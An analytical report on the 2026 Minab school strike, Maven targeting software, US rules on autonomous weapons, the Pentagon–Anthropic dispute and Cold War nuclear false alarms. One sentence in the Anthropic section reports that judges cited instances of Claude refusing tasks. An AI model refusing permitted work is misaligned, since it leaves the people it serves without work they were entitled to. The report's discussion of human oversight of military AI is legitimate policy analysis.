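Subtracting the Lamerd deaths from the UN total leaves 156, which is the prosecutor's figure. His count also seems the most reliable because it is itemised, and because an Iranian official had no obvious reason to report fewer deaths than his own government was citing against the United States. It lists 120 students, 26 teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Of the students, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, although most reports call it a girls' school. Bloomberg's slightly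 higher number of children may include some who were not enrolled there.

### One target every 86 seconds

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. This is the average time between strikes, not the time people spent on each target. Staff can work on many targets at once, and they prepared this list before the war. If a headquarters has 500 targets in hand at any time and finishes one every 86 seconds, each target spends about 12 hours in the process, though people might examine it for only a few minutes of that time.

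A better measure is the number of working hours available for each target. If *n* reviewers each have *h* hours to review *N* targets, the average is *nh*/*N* hours per target. At ten minutes per target, comparing 1,000 targets with recent satellite images would have taken about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 analysts. Finding 14 trained people in the week before a war may be difficult, but the United States military has the means to do it.

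The school was also a target for the first day, so the officers who prepared the strike were choosing targets before the war started. The captain of the *Vincennes*, by contrast, had minutes to decide about an aircraft he believed was attacking his ship. The officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. This explains why staff felt rushed, but their own side had chosen to impose that pressure, not the enemy. If the list was too long to check by the date the administration wanted, commanders could have shortened it.

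### Why nobody caught the mistake

The officials told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. This is probably true, but an explanation that spreads the blame is also convenient for a headquarters under investigation. The officials named four main causes, which were not equally important.

The outdated record is the strongest candidate for a cause. If someone had corrected it, the school would presumably have stayed off the list, even with the same software, deadline and staff. This kind of mistake predates Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners misidentified the building and the databases they consulted did not show the embassy's new location. But large databases will always contain some outdated entries, which is why armed forces check targets again before an attack.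 The outdated record therefore doesn't explain why the school stayed on the list.

Reliance on AI is harder to assess. According to the officials, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. It is not clear why they expected this. Their mistake differed slightly from ordinary automation bias, because they assumed the software performed a check that it may never have performed. If Maven raised no warning, someone who expected one could take its absence as evidence that the intelligence was current. A spreadsheet with the same old entry would have been less likely to create that impression.

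Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that people who use tools like Maven often understand them differently from what the contract says. An officer using the software may never have read the contract that sets out the supplier's obligations. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some have clearances at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. It would be useful to know whether any of them told users what Maven did not check.

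After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, although it does not establish that the company should have supplied one earlier. Such a check could not have compared the target's entry with the 2019 warning, which was in a system it could not read, so it would have had to recognise the school from images or public records.

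The cuts to civilian-harm staff removed people whose job included asking who was in or near a building. The Biden administration had built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them, cutting their staff by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. If each review took half an hour (an invented figure), ten people working 12-hour days would need just over four days to review 1,000 targets, and one person would need about six weeks.

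No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Even a full team of ten could have missed the school, because nobody asked the team to look. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have exposed the mistake. However, the team's usual work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and estimating the number of non-combatants there. A map of the neighbourhood would quite likely have shown the school, which had its own gate and website.

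On this evidence, the strike originated in the outdated record, and the best chance to prevent it was a new review by someone responsible for finding civilians. Leaving out the civilian-harm team seems at least as important as the use of Maven. The software may have contributed mostly by making the missing human check look unnecessary. However, that account depends entirely on the anonymous officials, who have not explained where the staff got their belief.

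### Negligence or a war crime

Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that the attack almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions, which the United States accepts as customary law. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Their case is strong because the planners had time before the war, the images were commercially available, and an American analyst had noticed the changes years earlier.

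Proportionality is less useful here, as Opinio Juris notes, because the attack was based on a mistake. A planner who believes a building contains only the Guard's sailors expects no civilian deaths inside it, so the strike passes the proportionality test however many children are in the classrooms. The failure came at the earlier step, when somebody should have verified what the building was.

A failure to take precautions makes the state responsible, but a criminal case also depends on what the accused knew. Amnesty International says that attacking without recognising the school would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of humanitarian law. If American forces knew a school stood next to the compound and did not take feasible precautions, such as striking at night, Amnesty says the attack would be reckless and should be investigated as a war crime. The officials' account fits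 gross negligence better, at least for the people who handled the target in February.

On 17 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story, reports that the mission found the United States had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission also found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, that there was no evidence of military use, and that the building was the intended point of impact. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission's report is not legally binding.

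Lawyers can question the finding on at least two points. In its most familiar sense, an indiscriminate attack is one the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective. The Minab missiles hit the building somebody had chosen. The mission presumably considers that an attacker who has not properly verified a building is not directing the attack at a military objective, but this stretches the usual meaning. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

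The finding also depends on recklessness being enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians in the Galić case, but many lawyers think the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge excludes it. The mission could attribute awareness of the risk to "the US", but even under the broader standard, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was aware of it. The analyst who knew about the changes did not choose the target, and the officer who approved the target may never have heard of the changes.

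A prosecutor might instead focus on the officer who approved the whole list. If one entry in 300 is wrong in this way, approving a single target carries a risk of a third of one per cent, which few courts would call substantial. An officer who approves 1,000 such targets has about a 96 per cent chance of approving at least one wrong one, and that chance rises as software helps to produce longer lists. If the officer also knew how few checks the staff had made, the argument for recklessness becomes much stronger, although it is unclear whether a court would treat awareness that some target was probably wrong as awareness of a risk to this school.

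Reuters reports that the UN mission found the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If this is right, it complicates the officials' account, because somebody had a recent reason to look at Minab and did more than carry forward an old classification. Both accounts could be true if intelligence placed the commander somewhere in the compound and the list of buildings came from the old record. But staff with recent intelligence about a person in the compound would have less excuse for using old information about its buildings.

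Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, suggested questions for the investigation in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026). People have also asked why Iran put a school beside a military facility. The law requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep civilians away from military objectives, and Amnesty International has called on Iran to do so. Iran may have failed in that duty, but an attacker would still have to verify the target.

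The American government rejected the UN report but, in the responses that the Associated Press quoted, did not dispute any particular fact about the school. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, citing what it called the Council's anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism.

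No international court has an obvious way to take the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. Iran has reason to be cautious about accepting, because the same UN report accuses its authorities of crimes against humanity against protesters, and they could be prosecuted too.

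### The admiral, the secretary and an unnamed officer

Nobody has publicly identified the officer who approved the school as a target. Central Command carried out the strike, but its commander may have approved the target personally, approved a list that contained it, or delegated the decision. Which office had to decide depends on American doctrine and on orders that remain secret.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, ordered the investigation. Commanders routinely order inquiries into their own forces, as General Crist did after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, so this alone is not evidence of a cover-up. But a thorough inquiry into Minab would have to examine how Cooper's headquarters prepared the list, why it left out the civilian-harm team and what its staff believed about Maven. The Pentagon has since elevated the investigation. In May, Cooper told members of Congress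 that he was committed to transparency. He also testified that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base.

This last statement conflicts with the satellite images, unless Cooper meant the wider site, which the school and the base had once shared. It is also a weak defence, because a school does not become a military objective by being next to missiles. If Central Command knew about the school before the strike, it had reason to take more care because the base was next door. If it learned of the school only afterwards, the statement does not explain how the building got onto the list.

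Hegseth is responsible in a different way, for cutting the civilian-harm teams. Nothing public shows that he personally approved the Minab target. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach him that linked the strike to those cuts. The resolution also cites Hegseth's removal of the most senior military lawyers and his attempt to repeal civilian-protection requirements that Congress had passed. These actions came before the strike and plausibly made it more likely, but the resolution does not identify who decided to plan without the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team.

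President Trump first claimed that Iran was responsible, then backed off. In June he told reporters that "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. On 24 June he also said "I don't think it was us", and on 14 July he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Yet officials involved in the investigation said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

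Congress has had little success in getting answers. In July, more than two dozen senators asked Cooper and Hegseth to publish an unclassified version of the findings within a week and explain how they would prevent another such mistake. On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth to explain civilian casualties in Iran, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*. Lawmakers also had difficulty visiting the command. A Pentagon memo of 3 March required Hegseth's personal approval for help with congressional trips to Central Command's region, according to an Atlantic report relayed by 72news.ru. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, was unable to see the American headquarters at Al Udeid in Qatar, and the Pentagon refused a request by Joni Ernst, a Republican, to visit bases.

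The officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not appear before the 3 November congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way. The Pentagon also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That review could help explain why the 2019 note never reached the main database.

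The report had not come out by the elections. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had still not said publicly why its missiles hit the school, and there was no public record of anyone losing a post, being reprimanded or facing charges over the strike. Investigators may have recommended discipline that remains secret, or they may have found so many small failures that no single person seemed to deserve it.

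The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation incomplete. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, plan to investigate the conduct of the war, according to a CNN report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*. Their committees will be able to subpoena the approval record for the Minab target, which should show who approved the target and what information that officer had about the building.

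## United States rules on who must approve the use of force

The public American rules deal mainly with who approves a weapon. Orders, delegations and rules of engagement determine who may approve a particular strike. Most of these are secret, which is partly why outsiders still do not know who approved the Minab target. No public rule appears to add a requirement for approval by a particular rank or post when software proposes the target.

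The central document is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, citing changes in technology, its own organisation and the security environment. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said the core of the directive "remains unchanged".

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

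The current public rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The main rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". An August 2018 government white paper called it a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

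This requirement concerns the weapon's design and does not oblige anyone to approve each target. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. A commander can exercise the judgement beforehand, by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then let the weapon find targets itself. A captain who enables an automatic gun before any missile appears would probably satisfy the rule, even if he never sees what the gun shoots at.

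There is a decent case for the vagueness. A rule that a person must approve every shot would ban automatic defences such as Phalanx, while a standard loose enough to allow Phalanx would be much too loose for a drone searching for trucks to attack on a public road. But the flexible wording also makes the standard hard to breach, because an official who wants a weapon can nearly always argue that its level of human judgement is appropriate, and a critic cannot cite a fixed minimum in reply.

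Other requirements in the directive are more precise. The military has to test a weapon against opponents who try to defeat it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input, though a drone with a jammed radio link can only break off. Its controls must report the system's status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The military departments must certify that operators have had suitable training. Some of these rules address the kind of confusion behind Patriot's second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003, when an officer may not have known which mode his batteries were in.

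### Three officials, twice

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Of the two kinds of drone in use in Ukraine, the one that pursues a marked truck is therefore semi-autonomous, and the one that searches for trucks is autonomous.

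Autonomous weapons need a senior review unless they are exempt. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgement, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the setting requires a new review.

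| System | Classification under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that pursues the truck its pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone that searches an area for a type of truck | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| A supervised turret that fires at people approaching a base | Autonomous; the exemption covers only materiel targets | Yes |
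| A jammer that disables drones by itself without killing or destroying | Autonomous, but exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
| A wire-guided missile, or a mine | Outside the directive | No |
| A program that ranks targets on a headquarters map | Outside the directive, on the usual reading | No |

Phalanx belongs in the third row, as does Patriot when it protects a base. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. An aircraft presumably counts as materiel even with a pilot inside, so limiting targets to materiel does not by itself protect friendly crews.

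The three officials approve a type of weapon, not individual attacks, and their approval does not determine which officer may order an attack. The directive leaves that to commanders, who must use the weapon in line with its testing and approval. They may not modify it to work outside an exemption without submitting it for review.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends heavily on how its sponsor intends it to be used. A drone with software capable of searching for trucks might still qualify if the service buying it intends operators to pick every target. The organisation that wants the weapon largely makes the first judgement, because it submits the systems that need review. A working group of officials from several offices advises on whether a review is necessary, but only when asked. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

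It is unclear how often the review has happened. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through it, and a Pentagon official declined in January 2023 to comment on individual systems (Human Rights Watch, 2023). There may have been nothing to review, the reviews may have been secret, or sponsors may have designed and described their weapons to avoid review. Congress has since demanded an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver, so its defence committees may know more than the public does.

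### Why software that proposes targets falls outside

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. This excludes most decision-support software, including the Maven Smart System if it is treated as a tool for intelligence and planning. The boundary is unclear, however, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions finding potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritizing selected targets. A program that does these things falls under the directive if it is part of a weapon's own fire control, but probably not if it displays targets on a map in a headquarters. As Maven passes more targets directly to the units that fire, someone could argue that it has become part of a weapon system.

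Even if that argument succeeded, no senior official would have to review Maven, because an officer still selects the targets and the system would therefore count as semi-autonomous. The rules on testing, training and controls would apply, however, and might have helped at Central Command, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them of stale intelligence.

Three senior officials must currently approve a drone that can find and attack a truck on its own, but none of them has to approve software that proposes a thousand buildings to a targeting staff. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is a weapon that attacks without a person approving the target. It does little to prevent an officer from approving a strike on a school because the record he is given describes it as a naval base.

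### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. The public knows its contents mainly through a June story by Bloomberg, which reviewed the document. NDTV carried the story.

The doctrine describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". It envisions a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the earlier farmyard example, this would move the colonel from an approval rule to a veto rule. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

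These passages are forecasts in a doctrine manual's new chapter on the future of targeting. They do not give a program, or the officer monitoring it, permission to attack anything, although some summaries wrongly present them as authority the Pentagon has already transferred to software. Under an appendix in the same manual, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

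A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official also promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a narrower commitment because someone has to decide which decisions are critical. Hegseth's testimony that "humans make decisions" is even less specific. It gave no office a new duty, and it would be true whether an officer spends 90 seconds or an hour on each target.

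The chapter still matters because planners use doctrine to decide what to buy and how to train. If the services build the kind of weapons it envisions, Directive 3000.09 will require a senior review unless the weapons fit an exemption. If the AI instead "initiates actions" inside a headquarters system, by opening a target file or sending a proposed order to a battery, the directive may not apply, so the shift to monitoring could begin in software that no senior weapons review covers.

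### The update that was due on 3 September

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, and the January 2023 version is still the latest available.

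The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have finished it and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It did, however, release both earlier versions of the directive. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days and explain why, so legislators would probably learn of a secret revision before the public did.

It is hard to predict what the new text will require. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, says the text could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum neither mentions the rule on human judgement nor orders the Pentagon to drop it. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals. A weapon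 that chose its own targets could fit this description if a commander had authorised it to do so.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed, which describes a person on the loop. The sentence that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" refers to obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy. Responsibility for strikes rests instead on other rules, including the law of war and the doctrine's appendix.

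### Lawyers, target staff and a new command

Other measures in 2026 changed the work of particular offices but, according to the available accounts, did not move engagement authority. One was the August instruction on the Military Targeting Committee, where the Joint Staff, the services and the commands coordinate targeting policy and standards. Such a committee can influence how analysts build and check a target list, the stage at which the Minab error arose, but it does not approve strikes.

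A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September puts more direct pressure on named people. It is meant to speed up the use of weapons against drones, and lawyers must generally finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body, ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

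Ten days may be plenty of time to review a familiar jammer, particularly since the memo directs offices to share completed reviews, but it could be very short for a gun with new recognition software whose errors nobody has measured. The period starts only when the lawyers have the information they need, which gives them some extra time. But the legal review is one of the main checks left for many counter-drone weapons, because those that defend crewed bases against materiel targets are exempt from the senior review. Requiring a signature to refuse a weapon also makes it easier for the lawyers to approve it.

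The memo does not change the rules on operational use. A base commander gets the weapon sooner but gains no new power to fire it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that Hegseth had reissued the memo, so details may differ between the two versions.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change more. Hegseth proposed it on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to have an initial capability by 1 October.

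Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind. The planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The mission they describe is mainly to build and supply uncrewed systems, though it also includes delivering "persistent combat power". The published timetable does not give the new commander authority over strikes in another commander's region.

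The new command would, however, need a place in Directive 3000.09, which makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing autonomous weapons, certifying operators and submitting systems for review. The directive names Special Operations Command because that command buys some of its own equipment. Autonomous Warfare Command would have similar "service-like authorities" but is not named. Unless the directive's overdue update adds it, or the existing services keep those duties, it will be unclear who must submit the command's drones for review. If the command also operates the drones, one commander would buy the weapons, certify the crews and use both in combat.

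The office that teaches the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines has shrunk to three staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only three of the office's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026 and that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The directive expects weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy, but three people can't give much help to more than 300 AI projects. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of those projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an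 early stage.

### Who may set limits: Anthropic or the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and in September 2025 it insisted that it be able to use them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* draws this account from the company's court petition, but AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that the two sides disagreed over these two restrictions. Hegseth rejected both restrictions and in March 2026 designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work.

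Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than the government's rule, Directive 3000.09, which permits such weapons after a review. The dispute was therefore about whether a supplier may add a restriction that the responsible officials have chosen not to impose. Anthropic did not have engagement authority over particular strikes and did not ask for it.

Officials have the better argument on the general question of who should set the limits. They answer to Congress and the courts, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint them, while nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also needs to know before an operation what the software will refuse to do. Anthropic's position is stronger on the narrower question of whether its product is fit for the job. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer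 usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. The case for leaving limits to officials also depends on whether they have set any. The main public limit is the word "appropriate" in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can change.

Congress could settle the matter by law. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but this is only an early step towards a statute.

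Trump sided with the Pentagon in his June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which a mission depends. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The text concerns a supplier's ability to interfere with a system. The government has treated contractual limits as the same kind of threat, although such a limit does not stop a weapon in flight. It may, however, let the supplier sue or stop providing updates.

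Federal courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California struck one down, finding it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The court granted a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that a supplier without hostile intent can still be a risk if its actions could limit functions the government considers necessary.

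Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains the evidence for that conclusion. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates, and they cited reported instances of the model refusing tasks. This reasoning could apply to almost any company that trains and updates software for the military, including one that places no limits on its use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that this creates uncertainty for contractors.

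The California ruling protects Anthropic from punishment for its opinions, and the Washington ruling lets officials exclude a company over the limits it imposes. Under both rulings the Pentagon can still buy from another supplier, and neither gives a supplier the right to decide how the Pentagon uses force.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence. The designation stays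 in force unless a court or the Pentagon lifts it.

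## Nuclear warning and launch: the decision reserved to a head of state

American rules rarely disclose which officer approves a conventional strike, but they make clear that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Computers took over much of the warning work long ago. From 1972, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters, linked its warning systems through computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to declassified documents.

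The evidence on the American false alarms is unusually good. It includes a Senate report, a congressional audit and secret memos from the defence secretary to the president. The Soviet evidence comes mostly from the memories of retired officers.

### Who could pass a warning upward

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described for the Senate how the American warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radars then tracked the missile. NORAD analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

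Duty officers discussed anything ambiguous in a "missile display conference". If the threat looked possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. Only a "missile attack conference" included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Four events in those years led to a threat assessment conference. The president's decision therefore depended on officers who dismissed nearly every warning before it reached him.

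### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. According to the National Security Archive, staff were testing software on NORAD's computers when a simulated attack somehow crossed into the live display. Press reports instead blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander was later unsure whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. His command had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of money.

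The system sent the warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, without anyone at NORAD having to decide to pass it on. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House cover note. SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there had noticed signs that the attack was not real. A Pentagon operations officer called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment, which may have come after the conference's.

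Ten fighters took off in the meantime. So did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president.

Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that a military aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979. Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the alarms that followed for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023), places the call in June 1980. His date seems more likely, because the June alarm began before 2:30 a.m. in Washington and filled the screens with twos and zeros.

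Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". There is no public record that anyone was disciplined. NORAD got a separate test site, which cost $16 million.

### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message formatted like a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

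At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. The duty controller sent crews to their bombers and tankers and had them start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD's staff could not see any of this because they had no display of what NORAD was sending to everyone else. The fault was in the equipment that prepared outgoing messages, and NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

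According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce. Yet SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first false display. The Pentagon duty officer also called a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. As part of that procedure, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that the alarm was false. Podvig calls the senators' explanation far too generous and sees no good reason why the officers did not stop earlier. He seems right, since a procedure that launches aircraft is poorly suited to telling people that there is no threat.

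NORAD then ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false attack. SAC started its engines a second time. The suspected chip may not fully explain the false alarms. During a six-second alarm on 28 May, one post's screen had shown 9,000 missiles, which stray twos could not produce, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again.

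SAC's controller had the authority to alert the bombers but little discretion, because he was instructed to alert them at any indication of an attack. After June, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data. GAO's 1981 audit, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, reports that NORAD's commander in chief now released all outgoing warnings himself. Both changes gave people back decisions that equipment or a standing instruction had made for them. Neither the audit nor the Senate report names anyone the military punished.

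Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since one duty officer could have the bombers' engines started, but a launch required the president. Brown also worried that after enough false alarms, someone might ignore a real one.

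### Petrov and the five missiles

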